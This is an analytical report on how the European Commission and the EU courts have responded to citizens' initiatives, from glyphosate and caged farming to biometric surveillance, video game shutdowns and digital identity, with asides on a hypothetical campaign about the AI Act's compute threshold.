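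When the Commission defers legislation, it may offer other measures instead, as it did with two initiatives on animal testing. In 2015 it told the organisers of Stop Vivisection that it shared their wish to phase out animal testing but that research still needed it. It kept the directive, promised to promote alternatives and held a conference. When the organisers complained, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had explained its position properly. In 2023 the Commission told the organisers of Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics that existing laws on cosmetics and chemicals already covered the field. It also argued that revising them would be premature while the General Court was considering two cases on how those laws fit together. It promised more research funding and a non-legislative roadmap instead of a bill.

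The European Commission presented that roadmap on 1 June 2026, a little over 34 months after its reply. It covers the phasing out of animal tests in chemical safety assessments and aims to speed up the use of other methods. The Commission delivered what it had promised, which is more than Brandt's account of deferral would suggest, since she warns that assessments can become indefinite substitutes for legislation. But it had promised much less than the organisers wanted, and companies that EU law requires to test chemicals on animals must still do so. The roadmap could lead to binding changes later, as regulators accept new methods one test at a time, but by then it would be very hard to tell what the initiative had contributed.

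### Glyphosate, step by step

The glyphosate initiative is the closest parallel to a campaign on a technical AI rule. The Commission can act on both glyphosate and the compute threshold without new legislation. In both cases, it relies on expert bodies, and the companies it regulates supply much of the evidence.

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2017) describes the approval procedure. A company applies to a member state, which drafts an assessment of the substance. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the draft together with the other member states. The Commission then proposes to approve or refuse the substance, a committee of national representatives votes, and the Commission adopts the result as a regulation. Each country separately authorises the weedkillers that contain the substance.

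Glyphosate had been under a review of this kind since 2012, with Germany writing the draft. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". EFSA considered the same question and found a cancer hazard unlikely. The Commission extended the existing approval and asked a third body, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), for its opinion. In March 2017 ECHA's committee concluded by consensus that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

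The Commission gave two main reasons why IARC and the EU agencies disagreed. IARC assessed both glyphosate and products containing it, while the EU assessed only glyphosate itself. IARC also considers only published studies, while the EU agencies had unpublished studies from manufacturers. The organisers objected to this reliance on unpublished company studies. Their three demands had different outcomes.

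| Demand | Reply in December 2017 | What followed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban glyphosate-based herbicides | Refused; the Commission renewed the approval for five years | Renewed again in 2023, for ten years | 1 |
| Base approvals only on published studies that public authorities commission | Promised a bill on transparency | Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 makes the studies public, but companies still commission them | 3 |
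| Set mandatory EU targets for cutting pesticide use | Refused; promised a progress report and common risk indicators | A non-binding 50% target in 2020; the bill for binding cuts failed | 2 |

Judging by the dates, the initiative had little chance of stopping the renewal. The organisers submitted 1,070,865 signatures on 6 October 2017, met the Commission on 23 October and had their hearing on 20 November. A week later the member states voted to renew the approval, and the Commission adopted the renewal on 12 December, the same day it replied to the initiative. The renewal was for five years, far below the maximum of fifteen, and public pressure may have contributed to the shorter period. However, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission promises more transparency in assessment of glyphosate* (2017), the Commission also took account of the Parliament's non-binding resolutions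 on glyphosate, and a group of governments led by France wanted to end its use altogether. So nobody can say how much of the reduction came from the signatures.

The Commission relied on its agencies' findings when it refused the ban. It said there were "neither scientific nor legal grounds" for one and pointed out that regulators in Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand agreed with EFSA and ECHA. The organisers disputed the legal claim. PAN Europe, a network of groups against pesticides, argued in *Commission rejects demands of #StopGlyphosate citizens’ initiative* that the law also allows the Commission to weigh scientific uncertainty, the precautionary principle and "other factors legitimate to the matter". The two sides therefore disagreed about whether an agency's finding settles the question or is only one consideration among several. On PAN Europe's reading, the Commission could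 have proposed to let the approval lapse, but it would have had to justify going against two of its own agencies and win over governments that had enough votes to renew.

The demand about studies posed no such problem, because meeting it did not require the Commission to say that the agencies were wrong. The Commission could also build on its recent review of food law. The regulation that it proposed in April 2018 appeared in the Official Journal in September 2019 and applied from 27 March 2021. The European Commission's *Ban glyphosate and protect people and the environment from toxic pesticides* lists its main changes:

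- The public automatically gets access to the studies that companies submit, except for narrowly defined confidential information.
- EFSA learns of every study a company commissions, so that companies cannot hold back unfavourable results.
- The Commission can ask EFSA to commission extra studies to check the evidence, and can send inspectors to laboratories.
- National governments, the Parliament and civil society have seats on EFSA's management board.

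The new law went further than the organisers had asked in one respect, because it covers the whole food chain and not only pesticides. But manufacturers still commission the studies, which the organisers had wanted public authorities to do. PAN Europe said the Commission had offered to meet one aspect of one of the three demands. It also argued that EU law already required EFSA to release the studies. Even so, automatic publication saves critics from having to request each study and go to court when EFSA refuses.

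The substance of the decision might have changed later if open data had exposed errors in the assessment, but so far that has not happened for glyphosate. In 2022 the Commission extended the approval by a year because EFSA needed more time. ECHA again declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen, and in July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern. The member states twice failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewal, which left the decision to the Commission. In November 2023 it renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033, but prohibited farmers from spraying glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest. That restriction came from the ordinary renewal procedure, six years after the initiative.

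The organisers thus changed how officials handle evidence but not the conclusion that officials draw from it. A campaign to lower the compute threshold to 10^24 FLOP would probably meet the same obstacle. The Commission could reply that its technical experts see no reason to change the number, and the organisers would have to show that the experts were wrong. The organisers might do better to ask for the evidence to be published, such as the Commission's data on training compute and model capabilities behind the threshold, or developers' safety tests. The agencies had decades of toxicology on glyphosate, whereas the link between training compute and danger is much less settled. The scientific case would therefore be weaker both for the Commission's refusal to move the threshold and for the organisers' preferred number.

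### Have initiatives led to EU laws?

In August 2025, Commission spokesperson Olof Gill told Euronews that successful initiatives had "triggered" the new Drinking Water Directive, the regulation on food safety studies and the Nature Restoration Law. In The Brussels Times' *European Citizens’ Initiative turns 15, drives EU law with 20 million voices* (2026), the Commission's examples were campaigns on bees, drinking water and shark fins.

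The European Free Alliance (EFA), a European political party that unites regionalist and pro-independence parties, takes the opposite view. It had supported the initiative on regional funds, which the Commission rejected in September 2025. The next day, EFA wrote in *A heavy blow to direct democracy* that in 13 years "not a single legislative act has followed" from citizens' proposals.

EFA and the Commission disagree mainly because they count different things. EFA is right if a law must contain what the organisers asked for, since no initiative has reached level 4. Four have reached level 3, though, so the Commission is right if a binding change on a related point is enough. EFA overstates its case when it says that no act has followed, because the Commission proposed the 2019 regulation explicitly in response to the glyphosate initiative's second demand. EFA's headline makes the narrower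 claim that no "direct" legislative act has followed.

The Commission overstates its case more seriously when it says that initiatives "triggered" these results, because that means they caused them. The claim is fair for the regulation on food safety studies and plausible for the access duties in the water directive. It is much weaker for the Nature Restoration Law, which the Commission had already proposed when it answered the bee campaign. The new codes for shark fins change the customs tariff but leave the trade legal. The Commission's published list of results also includes a recommendation that it has yet to adopt and studies on cages and fur that may not lead to any action.

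Defenders of the instrument say its main effect, which both sides miss, is to put subjects on the political agenda. In Müller (2026), *Can European Citizens' Initiatives push Brussels to act and bring change?*, Nino Kavelashvili, an official ambassador for the ECI, says that without My Voice, My Choice the EU might not be discussing abortion as a public health issue. Alemanno argues that unsuccessful initiatives have often achieved more politically than successful ones. He cites One Single Tariff, a campaign against mobile roaming charges, which would rate level 0 here. It failed to collect enough signatures, but he says it helped build pressure to abolish the charges. However, the EU had been capping roaming charges by law since 2007, five years before the first initiative could collect a signature, so the campaign at most pushed in a direction the Commission had already chosen.

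## What the EU courts can force the Commission to do

Organisers who dislike the Commission's reply can challenge it in court. The General Court hears such cases first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Organisers lost two leading cases about refusals, in 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, organisers won a case about a promise the Commission had not kept.

### Why the Commission can refuse

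Under Article 17(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the Parliament and the Council can normally adopt a law only if the Commission has proposed it. Brandt calls this right of initiative exclusive, though the treaties allow some exceptions. The usual justification is that the Commission acts independently and in the general interest of the EU.

After the Commission refused to act on One of Us, the initiative on embryo destruction, Patrick Grégor Puppinck and his six fellow organisers went to court. They argued that the Commission had to submit a proposal in response to a successful initiative, which requires at least a million signatures. They lost in the General Court in 2018 and again in the Court of Justice on 19 December 2019 (case C-418/18 P, Puppinck).

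The organisers did establish that courts can review the Commission's reply to an initiative. The Commission had argued that they could not, because the reply only described how it meant to proceed. The General Court disagreed, as Vogiatzis (2020) explains in *The Commission's 'Communication' on a Successful European Citizens' Initiative before the Court*, because the reply is the Commission's final position and ends a demanding procedure that the organisers have completed. The court also reasoned that people would be deterred from starting initiatives if the Commission could refuse them arbitrarily. By contrast, the courts do not review how the European Parliament handles an admissible petition, because they treat this as a political choice.

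In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), the Court started from the wording of the treaty, under which citizens "invite" the Commission to make a proposal. It held that the Commission's power to decide what to propose is part of the balance between the EU institutions. Requests from the Parliament and the Council do not take away that power, so the Court reasoned that an initiative cannot do so either. The organisers objected that this made initiatives ineffective. The Court replied that an initiative's value lies in letting citizens start a debate within the institutions, and not in "certainty of outcome".

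Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, also doubted that legislators would have made registration so easy if every successful initiative led to a compulsory proposal. He thought the Commission would lose its independence if it had to follow a fairly small number of citizens (a million people are about 0.2 percent of the EU's population). Vogiatzis considers the judgment balanced, but points to research suggesting that national governments heavily influence what the Commission proposes, which would make it less independent in practice than in law.

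The organisers also argued that, because the Commission needs solid reasons to withdraw a proposal, it should need equally solid reasons to refuse to make one that a million people had asked for. Bobek answered that a withdrawal interrupts work that the Parliament and the Council have already begun, whereas a reply to an initiative comes before any legislative procedure. The Court also rejected the analogy, so the Commission needs stronger reasons to withdraw its own proposal than to refuse an initiative.

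Organisers are therefore entitled to a reasoned answer, but judges review it lightly. They check whether the Commission gave sufficient reasons and whether it made a "manifest error of assessment", which covers only extreme and obvious mistakes. In its reply to One of Us, the Commission cited a World Health Organization publication to argue that EU funding of health services, including abortion, reduced unsafe abortions and so the risk of maternal death. The Court found no manifest error in that argument. If the Commission told our organisers that 10^25 FLOP was still the right threshold and cited a reputable expert report, the courts would very probably uphold its reply, even if other experts disagreed.

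The organisers of Minority SafePack went to court over whether the Commission had given sufficient reasons for refusing their proposals. The General Court held in November 2022 that it had, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has given sufficient reasons for refusal to launch legislative initiative*. The organisers appealed on the same ground in case C-26/23 P, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 5 June 2025, according to the European Citizens' Initiative's *Final Court judgment on the Commission Communication replying to the ECI* (2025). An ordinary chamber decided the appeal, whereas the Grand Chamber had decided Puppinck, which suggests that the judges saw little new law in the case.

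Puppinck makes one exception, where EU law already obliges the Commission to make a proposal. A statute with a clear instruction and a date would therefore give organisers a stronger claim than any number of signatures. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold "when necessary", but it sets no date and lets the Commission decide when an amendment is necessary.

### End the Cage Age: a promise with a date

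The charity Compassion in World Farming launched End the Cage Age in 2018 to seek a ban on cages for several kinds of farmed animals, including hens, pigs, calves and rabbits. The initiative collected 1.4 million signatures and reached the national minimum in 18 member states. In June 2021 the Commission promised to propose, by the end of 2023, a ban covering every species and category in the initiative. Alemanno, quoted in The Good Lobby's *Court hearing puts EU participatory democracy on trial* (2026), calls End the Cage Age the only initiative ever to win a full commitment from the Commission.

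By autumn 2023 the Commission had still not presented a bill. On 26 October members of the European Parliament asked whether it still intended to. They cited reports in The Guardian and by the investigative group Lighthouse Reports that lobbyists had derailed the Commission's animal-welfare plans (European Parliament, 2023). In November the citizens' committee, the group of organisers legally responsible for the initiative, formally called on the Commission to confirm its intention and set a new timeline. The committee also asked to see the Commission's file on the initiative.

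The Commission let the deadline pass. It had presented two other animal-welfare bills that December, and in January 2024 it told the Parliament that it needed to consult more on the costs of cage-free farming and the length of the transition (European Parliament, 2024). On 5 February Commissioner Stella Kyriakides wrote to the committee that the Commission still intended to act, but she gave no new date and refused access to the file. The committee sued on 16 March.

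Supporters of the initiative had meanwhile turned to the European Ombudsman, who cannot impose a remedy but can criticise maladministration, including conduct that a court would allow. The Ombudsman stays out of political questions, and it was once doubtful whether the office could examine the Commission's replies to initiatives. It did so in 2017 for Stop Vivisection, and Vogiatzis argues that the Puppinck judgment has since removed the doubt.

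The complainants wrote to the Commission in October 2023 and received no answer. In December the Ombudsman's director of inquiries asked the Commission to reply by the end of January (Hickey, 2023, *How the European Commission responded to the European Citizens' Initiative*). The Commission replied, and the complainants then wanted the Ombudsman to examine the content of the reply. By that time the citizens' committee had gone to court, and the EU treaties bar the Ombudsman from investigating facts that are before a court. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in the above cases on how the European Commission responded* (2024) closed the inquiry on 29 May. The Ombudsman had obtained a letter for the complainants but never assessed the missed deadline. Organisers who want that assessment need it before anyone sues over the same facts, and the deadlines for suing are short.

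While the case was pending, the Commission split its promise into parts. Olivér Várhelyi, the new commissioner for animal welfare, told the Parliament in December 2024 that the initiative would be implemented in 2026 for certain sectors, according to The ECI Campaign's *EU Court's decision to limit NGOs in cage-free case raises concerns*. In March 2025 he promised to phase out cages sector by sector, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission commits to presenting proposals by 2026 on gradual elimination*. A livestock strategy of July 2026 set a date of the end of 2026 for proposals on laying hens and chickens raised for meat, and July 2027 for pigs. The strategy gave no dates for rabbits, calves, ducks, geese and quail, according to Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026).

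### The judgment of 25 November 2026

The committee asked the General Court to declare that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt a new timeline, and to annul the refusal to open the file, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 March 2024* (2024). The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reports that at the hearing in March 2026 the Commission argued that the timeline in its 2021 reply was indicative and not binding.

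Before considering the timeline, the judges had to decide whether the committee could bring the first claim. An institution can normally defeat an action for failure to act by showing that it has already taken a position on the request. The Commission had sent a letter, but the Court held that it had not taken a position. The Court also held that the act the committee wanted would have binding legal effects, according to the headnote in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-151/24 (End the Cage Age vs Comisión)* (2026). If the judges had accepted that a timeline was only indicative, the claim would probably have failed at this stage.

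According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026), the General Court held that the Commission's duty to set a timeline for the action it intends to take lasts as long as it still intends to act. If the original dates pass, the Commission must amend its reply and set new ones.

The judges derived this from the purpose of a timeline. The Commission has to keep citizens informed of its progress and the Parliament has to assess what the Commission has done, and both need current dates to do so. Citizens also need the dates to take part in public debate, including debate about what happens after the reply. The Court relied here on the purpose of initiatives set out in Puppinck, which is to start a debate and not to guarantee a law. The Commission therefore cannot leave participants in that debate without basic information. The Court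 also relied on the principle of good administration, which entitles people dealing with EU institutions to precise information.

The committee lost its claim for access to the file. It had relied on the right in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights to see one's own file. The General Court held that people can use this right even in procedures that cannot end in a decision against them. But the right does not cover the preparation of measures of general application, such as a reply to an initiative or a draft law. So the organisers cannot use it to find out what lobbyists told the Commission after it made its promise.

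Apelblat (2026), in *EU court rules Commission broke its promise to 'End the Cage Age'*, thinks the committee would probably have won if it had relied instead on the EU's regulation on public access to documents. That regulation is the better route, but success is less certain than he suggests, because it lets institutions withhold some documents whose release would seriously undermine a decision they have yet to take.

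### What the Commission still does not have to do

When the General Court finds that an institution has failed to act, the institution must take the measures needed to comply with the judgment. Here, the Commission must set a new timeline, but it does not have to propose a ban on cages.

| What the Commission might do | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Set new dates for every species in the 2021 reply | It complies |
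| Set dates only for hens, meat chickens and pigs | It falls short, unless it says that it has dropped the other species |
| Announce that it no longer intends to ban cages | The duty to set a timeline ends, but courts could probably review its reasons, lightly |
| Set a new date and miss it | It must set another |
| Do nothing | It remains in breach |

The Commission could therefore keep postponing a bill as long as it announced each delay. The General Court's summary gives no limit on how distant a new date may be. But the Commission can no longer let a deadline pass, say that it still intends to act, and give no new date, as it did in February 2024.

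Campaigners disagree about how much they have won. Annamaria Pisapia, spokesperson for the citizens' committee, called the judgment a historic victory for animals and democracy. Olga Kikou, her colleague on the committee, told The Brussels Times that "a promise made to citizens is not optional", but under the judgment the Commission can still abandon the promise if it says so openly. Gabriela Kubíková explains more accurately in the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that the Commission need only state its intentions clearly. Her institute also notes that the Commission's work programme for 2027 does not mention the promised revision of the rules for hens, meat chickens and pigs.

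The EU was nevertheless already working on a ban on caged hen farming before the judgment, and Harvey (2026) reported the plan in mid-November in *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming*. According to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026), a leaked draft would give egg producers 12 years to change, so cages could remain until 2040, 22 years after the Commission registered the initiative. Kikou objects that nearly two thirds of the industry is already cage-free. If the Parliament and the Council adopted such a ban, End the Cage Age would arguably become the first initiative to reach level 4, though only for one species. A new timeline alone would leave it at level 1.

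The Commission can appeal to the Court of Justice until early February 2027, two months and ten days after being notified of the judgment. Coverage in the days after the judgment mentioned no appeal. An appeal would not normally suspend the judgment, so the Commission would still have to publish a timeline in the meantime.

### Does the judgment give the Commission a reason to promise less?

The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy warns that the judgment could have a "chilling effect". Since the duty to update a timeline depends on the Commission's intention to act, the Commission could avoid it by promising less, for example by saying that it will "consider the need for legislation" without committing to a bill.

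Past replies suggest that the Commission already promises bills so rarely that the judgment on cages can do little to discourage it. Only two of its 14 replies promised a bill, on glyphosate in 2017 and on cages in 2021. None of the eight replies since then has done so, and four of them came before the cage lawsuit began. The trouble over cages may have made the Commission more cautious, but the judgment cannot explain why the promises stopped.

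The Commission also faces only minor consequences under the judgment if it breaks a promise. It has to publish a new date or admit that it has changed its mind, but it isn't fined or forced to propose a bill. The admission is the more serious consequence, because the commissioner has to refuse in public and opponents of a reform can no longer rely on quiet delay. That may well deter officials from promising a specific bill they doubt they can deliver. But the dates in such a promise would have been of little use to organisers anyway.

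The duty still partly applies when the Commission's reply is vague, because it covers all the measures that the Commission intends to take. If the Commission promised our organisers a review of the compute threshold by the end of 2027 and missed the date, they could demand a new date, but not that the review recommend a threshold of 10^24. The organisers of Stop Finning might use the same argument, since the Commission was still studying a ban on the fin trade two years after its reply.

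The Commission's first reply under the new rule will probably be to the initiative on the EU's agreement with Israel. That reply is due around May 2027.

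## European initiatives on AI and digital technology

The organisers of Reclaim Your Face tried to get a ban on biometric mass surveillance into the AI Act while the EU was still writing it. Biometric mass surveillance means systems that identify or judge people in public by their faces, bodies or behaviour. Digital Watch's *European Commission registers citizens’ initiative calling for ban on biometric mass surveillance* lists four civil liberties and technology groups among those behind the campaign: Access Now, Article 19, Privacy International and European Digital Rights (EDRi). The organisers launched the campaign in November 2020, and the Commission registered their initiative on 7 January 2021.

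Wahl (2021) reports in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* that the organisers wanted the EU to prohibit "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses" of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. They wanted to bar public and private bodies from developing, deploying or using such systems insofar as these could interfere unnecessarily or disproportionately with fundamental rights. That condition made the text milder than the campaign. EDRi told supporters that a ban was the only hope, but a police force could accept the whole text and still argue that its cameras were necessary and proportionate.

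Signature collection opened in February 2021. The EU had extended the usual twelve months because of the pandemic, which gave the organisers until August 2022. They fell far short of a million signatures, probably collecting fewer than 100,000. No verified figure exists because national authorities check signatures only when organisers have enough to submit.

Several things probably worked against these initiatives. Digital-rights groups have expert staff but far fewer members than the animal charities behind End the Cage Age, and the pandemic made it hard to collect signatures in the street. People who worry about surveillance may also dislike entering an identity number in an EU form, as most member states require. EDRi had promised supporters that success would force the Commission to respond and would open a debate in the Parliament. Once the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021,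 that debate was going to happen anyway, and lobbying members of the Parliament was probably a better use of a small staff's time.

### How much of the demand became law

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits. Its bans on biometric systems have applied since February 2025 and cover part of what the organisers wanted.

| Demand | Final text of the AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
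| No indiscriminate surveillance, live | Police may not identify people remotely and in real time in public spaces, except to find victims or missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of listed serious crimes | Partial |
| No indiscriminate surveillance, from recordings | Article 5 has no ban; a separate article makes police get authorisation to search footage for a suspect | Weak |
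| No indiscriminate collection of faces | Nobody may build facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage | Close |
| No arbitrary targeting | Nobody may use biometrics to sort individuals by inferred race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation; some police uses are exempt | Partial |
| The same rules for private bodies | The bans on scraping, sorting and reading emotions at work or in schools bind companies; the ban on real-time identification covers only law enforcement | Partial |
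| No development | For most of these systems the Act bans sale and use; for real-time identification it bans only use | Weak |

Police can use the exceptions for live identification only if their country first passes a law allowing it, and a country may set stricter limits than the Act or pass no law at all. The campaigners could therefore still win a full ban on police use country by country. Where national law allows it, police need approval for each use from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can request it up to 24 hours after they start. The Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security.

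The initiative is at level 0 on the outcome scale because it never qualified for a formal answer. The law itself would be at level 3 if the scale ignored how it came about, but whether the campaign influenced the law is an open question.

The Commission had been considering such a ban before the campaign began. A draft of its policy paper on AI, leaked in January 2020, discussed prohibiting facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but the Commission dropped the idea from the final paper. The bill it proposed on 21 April 2021 already included the ban on real-time identification by police, with its exceptions. The initiative had started collecting signatures only about two months earlier, so it is very unlikely to have led to the ban.

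The bans on scraping faces, sorting people by biometrics and reading emotions were missing from the Commission's bill and from the position that national governments took in December 2022. The Parliament added them in June 2023, along with a ban on real-time identification in public that had no exceptions for the police. In the final negotiations that December, the Parliament gave up the absolute ban and kept narrower versions of the other three. So the clauses that most resemble the initiative came from the Parliament, which had heard the same arguments from several sources. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities had jointly called for bans on recognising people in public, on sorting them by biometrics and on most emotion recognition. Legislators also had the example of Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of faces from the web.

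The Act's wording shows little sign of the campaign. The preamble justifies the scraping ban partly on the grounds that scraping adds to the "feeling of mass surveillance", but many critics of Clearview used that phrase. Most likely, the groups behind Reclaim Your Face helped to persuade members of the Parliament because they were experienced lobbyists with a bill to amend, and the signatures added little. Collection had ended ten months before the Parliament voted, and the total was too small to put electoral pressure on members.

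### Stop Destroying Videogames

Unlike Reclaim Your Face, Stop Destroying Videogames collected enough signatures, but there was no bill on its subject to amend. Ross Scott, who makes YouTube videos, started the campaign, better known as Stop Killing Games, in 2024. It grew after the publisher Ubisoft shut down its racing game The Crew that year, which left everyone who had bought the game unable to play it.

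Many modern games work only while they can contact the publisher's servers. Some need the servers to run the game itself, for example to pair players and host their matches. Others, including some single-player games, connect only to check that the player has a valid licence. Both kinds can stop working when the publisher switches off the servers. The organisers asked for a law requiring publishers who sell or license games in the EU to leave them in a playable state. They did not want to take over the intellectual property or expect publishers to spend money on a game after ending support for it.

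The organisers requested registration on 4 May 2024 and collected signatures for the full year to 31 July 2025. The European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026) gives the verified total as 1,294,188, with the minimum reached in 24 member states. The organisers submitted the initiative on 26 January 2026. At later meetings and hearings, they stressed that the initiative covered only games that developers had yet to make. The Commission replied on 16 June, ahead of its 27 July deadline.

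### Why the Commission refused

In its reply, the European Commission said that a legal duty to keep games playable "would not be proportionate". Under the treaty principle of proportionality, the EU may not go further than its aims require. When the Commission registered the initiative in 2024, it warned that it was leaving the question of proportionality open.

Much of the Commission's reply concerns intellectual property. Copyright holders may decide how others use their work and for how long, and a duty to keep a game running would limit that choice. Sports and racing games often contain other companies' trademarks under licences that expire. Server software and anti-cheat systems may be trade secrets, which publishers would have to reveal if players ran the servers themselves. The Commission also cited the cost of engineering and testing, and noted that 26 percent of European game developers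 had lost their jobs within twelve months in 2024 and 2025. It added that players could face security and safety risks on servers the publisher no longer controlled.

These reasons are stronger against a duty covering every existing game than against the organisers' demand, which the Commission recorded as limited to future games. Publishers of future games can negotiate licences and design servers with the end of support in mind, but the Commission did not estimate what this planning would cost. The job losses show that the industry is in difficulty but are weak evidence of what the rule would cost. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and its French member had also told the Commission that single-player games which connect only to check the player's identity could easily stay functional. The Commission did not consider a duty limited to those games.

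A California bill shows that a narrower rule can be drafted. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) describes the Protect Our Games Act, which would require publishers who discontinue a game to offer a way to keep playing, such as an offline mode or community servers, unless security or legal obstacles make this impossible. A state senate committee passed the bill on 29 June 2026. Such an exception would answer several of the Commission's objections, although publishers could dispute in each case whether it applies.

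The Commission described its refusal differently to the press. According to the European Commission's *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), it "cannot" propose such a duty at this stage, partly because of existing intellectual property rights. PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games says 'the fight goes on'* took this to mean that existing law takes precedence over new regulation. But the Commission can propose changes to the EU's copyright directives, and in 2024 the Commission found that the initiative was not manifestly outside its powers. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights does protect intellectual property and the freedom to run a business, so a new law would have to be balanced against those rights. The refusal is therefore a judgment about that balance, which campaigners can dispute.

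### What players can already claim

The Commission also argued that consumer law protects players well enough. Sellers of digital content must tell buyers how long a contract lasts and how it can end. A contract term that lets a publisher end the service without a clear reason or reasonable notice may be unfair and therefore not binding. Under a 2019 directive on digital content, which has applied since January 2022, a buyer can claim a refund if the service ends sooner than a consumer could reasonably expect. A player who pays in advance for five years and loses the game after four should get a refund for the fifth. Refunds can also cover in-game purchases and unspent currency.

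This part of the reply may be more useful to players than the promises that follow it, because lawyers can quote it to publishers. But most games have no fixed term, so each claim depends on what buyers could reasonably expect from that game, and a publisher can lower those expectations by stating an end date before the sale. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the directive. A refund also doesn't let players keep their games, which BEUC pointed out matters more to them than compensation.

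The Commission made three promises.

| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| Talks with publishers and consumer groups about a voluntary code for ending support of games | To begin by the end of 2026 |
| A report on the digital content directive that covers discontinued games and services | By the end of 2026 |
| Work with consumer authorities and organisations to make players' rights better known | None |

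If the Commission misses either date and still intends to act, the End the Cage Age judgment of November 2026 requires it to set a new date. The Commission does not have to produce a code. Even a finished code would be weaker than the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, though the two may look similar. AI companies use the code of practice to show that they meet duties the Act already imposes on them. Game publishers would have no such duties, so they could ignore their code without breaking any rule. The initiative is at level 1, and it would reach level 2 if the Commission adopted a code that set out what publishers should do.

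### The industry and the organisers

Video Games Europe, which represents the industry, and the European Games Developer Federation (EGDF) opposed a general duty. They told the Commission that studios might have to rebuild games extensively to remove their dependence on servers, anti-cheat systems and payment features, and that this would disrupt business models based on selling licences. After the reply, EGDF agreed that a "blanket legal obligation" was not viable and supported a code that suited small studios. It also wanted public money for game museums and archives, and copyright exceptions that would let them emulate old servers. These measures would preserve games as cultural heritage, but most people who had bought a game would still lose their copy.

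In an open letter to Commission officials the week before the reply, the organisers accused the industry's lobby groups of misrepresenting the initiative's aim, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Stop Killing Games Warns EU Commission of Misdirection*. EGDF's phrase "all games playable" partly supports this complaint, since the organisers had excluded existing games and asked only for a reasonably functional state. But the industry's worry about server-based games also applies to future games, because one designed around thousands of simultaneous players may have no simple offline version.

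Moritz Katzner, one of the organisers, said the refusal surprised nobody, according to PC Gamer. Scott said the campaign would now try to get its demand into the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer-protection law, and claimed majority support in the Parliament. The Commission presented that bill in November 2026 (Steininger, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The trade bodies called it "game over" for their industry, but they were objecting to its limits on loot boxes (paid random rewards), virtual currencies, pay-to-win features and techniques that keep people playing (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026).

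An amendment is a more promising route than a second initiative, because members of the Parliament can propose one without the Commission's permission. But if the Commission opposes an amendment, the Council can normally accept it only by unanimous vote, unless the two institutions end up in formal conciliation, so Scott's majority in the Parliament, if it exists, is not enough. If an amendment succeeds, Stop Destroying Videogames would move from level 1 to level 3 or 4. The campaign would also have a much better claim to have caused the change than Reclaim Your Face has, because no official had planned it.

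The campaigners also have options outside the EU institutions. According to Rodriguez-Amat, the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir began a court case over The Crew in March 2026. A ruling in its favour could make shutdowns expensive without any new law.

### Digital initiatives registered in 2026

On 22 July 2026 the Commission registered the initiative "Stop Killing The Internet: No Digital ID & No Age Verification". In June, Katzner had said that Stop Killing Games was building a team called Stop Killing the Internet, so the people behind the games campaign are very probably involved. The organisers have until 22 January 2027 to start collecting signatures.

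The title is more radical than the text. The title rejects digital identity and age checks altogether, while the text wants them to remain "voluntary, privacy-preserving and non-discriminatory" when people use online services. Cuomo (2026), in *The Commission has registered the citizens’ initiative calling for “privacy-friendly” digital identity*, lists the detailed demands. They include:

- age checks that are anonymous or pseudonymous and use privacy-preserving cryptography, which can prove that someone is over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth;
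- a technical and legal ban on tracking people from one service to another;
- open standards, and cryptographic protocols that anyone can verify;
- independent audits of security and fundamental rights;
- equivalent alternatives for people who do not want to use a digital system.

Most of these are technical rules, so the initiative is unusually specific. The organisers also want the Parliament to scrutinise the implementing acts that define technical specifications. At present, representatives of national governments vote on most implementing acts of any importance. The Parliament can only object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, and the Commission may keep the draft anyway.

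If the initiative reaches a million signatures, the Commission will respond to its text, which doesn't match its title. People who sign because of the title may want no age checks at all, but the Commission could fairly say that a voluntary, privacy-friendly system already meets most of the demands in the text.

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission registered the initiative "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance", according to the Commission's news page. IA is the abbreviation for AI in French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, and the dot suggests an internet domain. Judging by the title, the organisers want the EU to create its own digital space, not to change what AI developers must do. They have until 6 April 2027 to start collecting signatures.

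Two other initiatives registered in 2026 are connected to AI or digital technology. The organisers of "European Public Social Network" want a law to set up a social network funded by the EU institutions, according to heise online's *Citizen initiative for European social network takes first step*. Franz Schaefer, who is involved in the initiative for an unconditional basic income registered in July, wrote on the EU's forum for initiatives that progress in AI was one of its motives.

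### Proposals that are still ideas

People who want to start an initiative can describe it on the European Citizens' Initiative Forum and look for partners there. A forum post has no legal standing, and most of its readers never act on it. Several recent posts concern AI or digital security.

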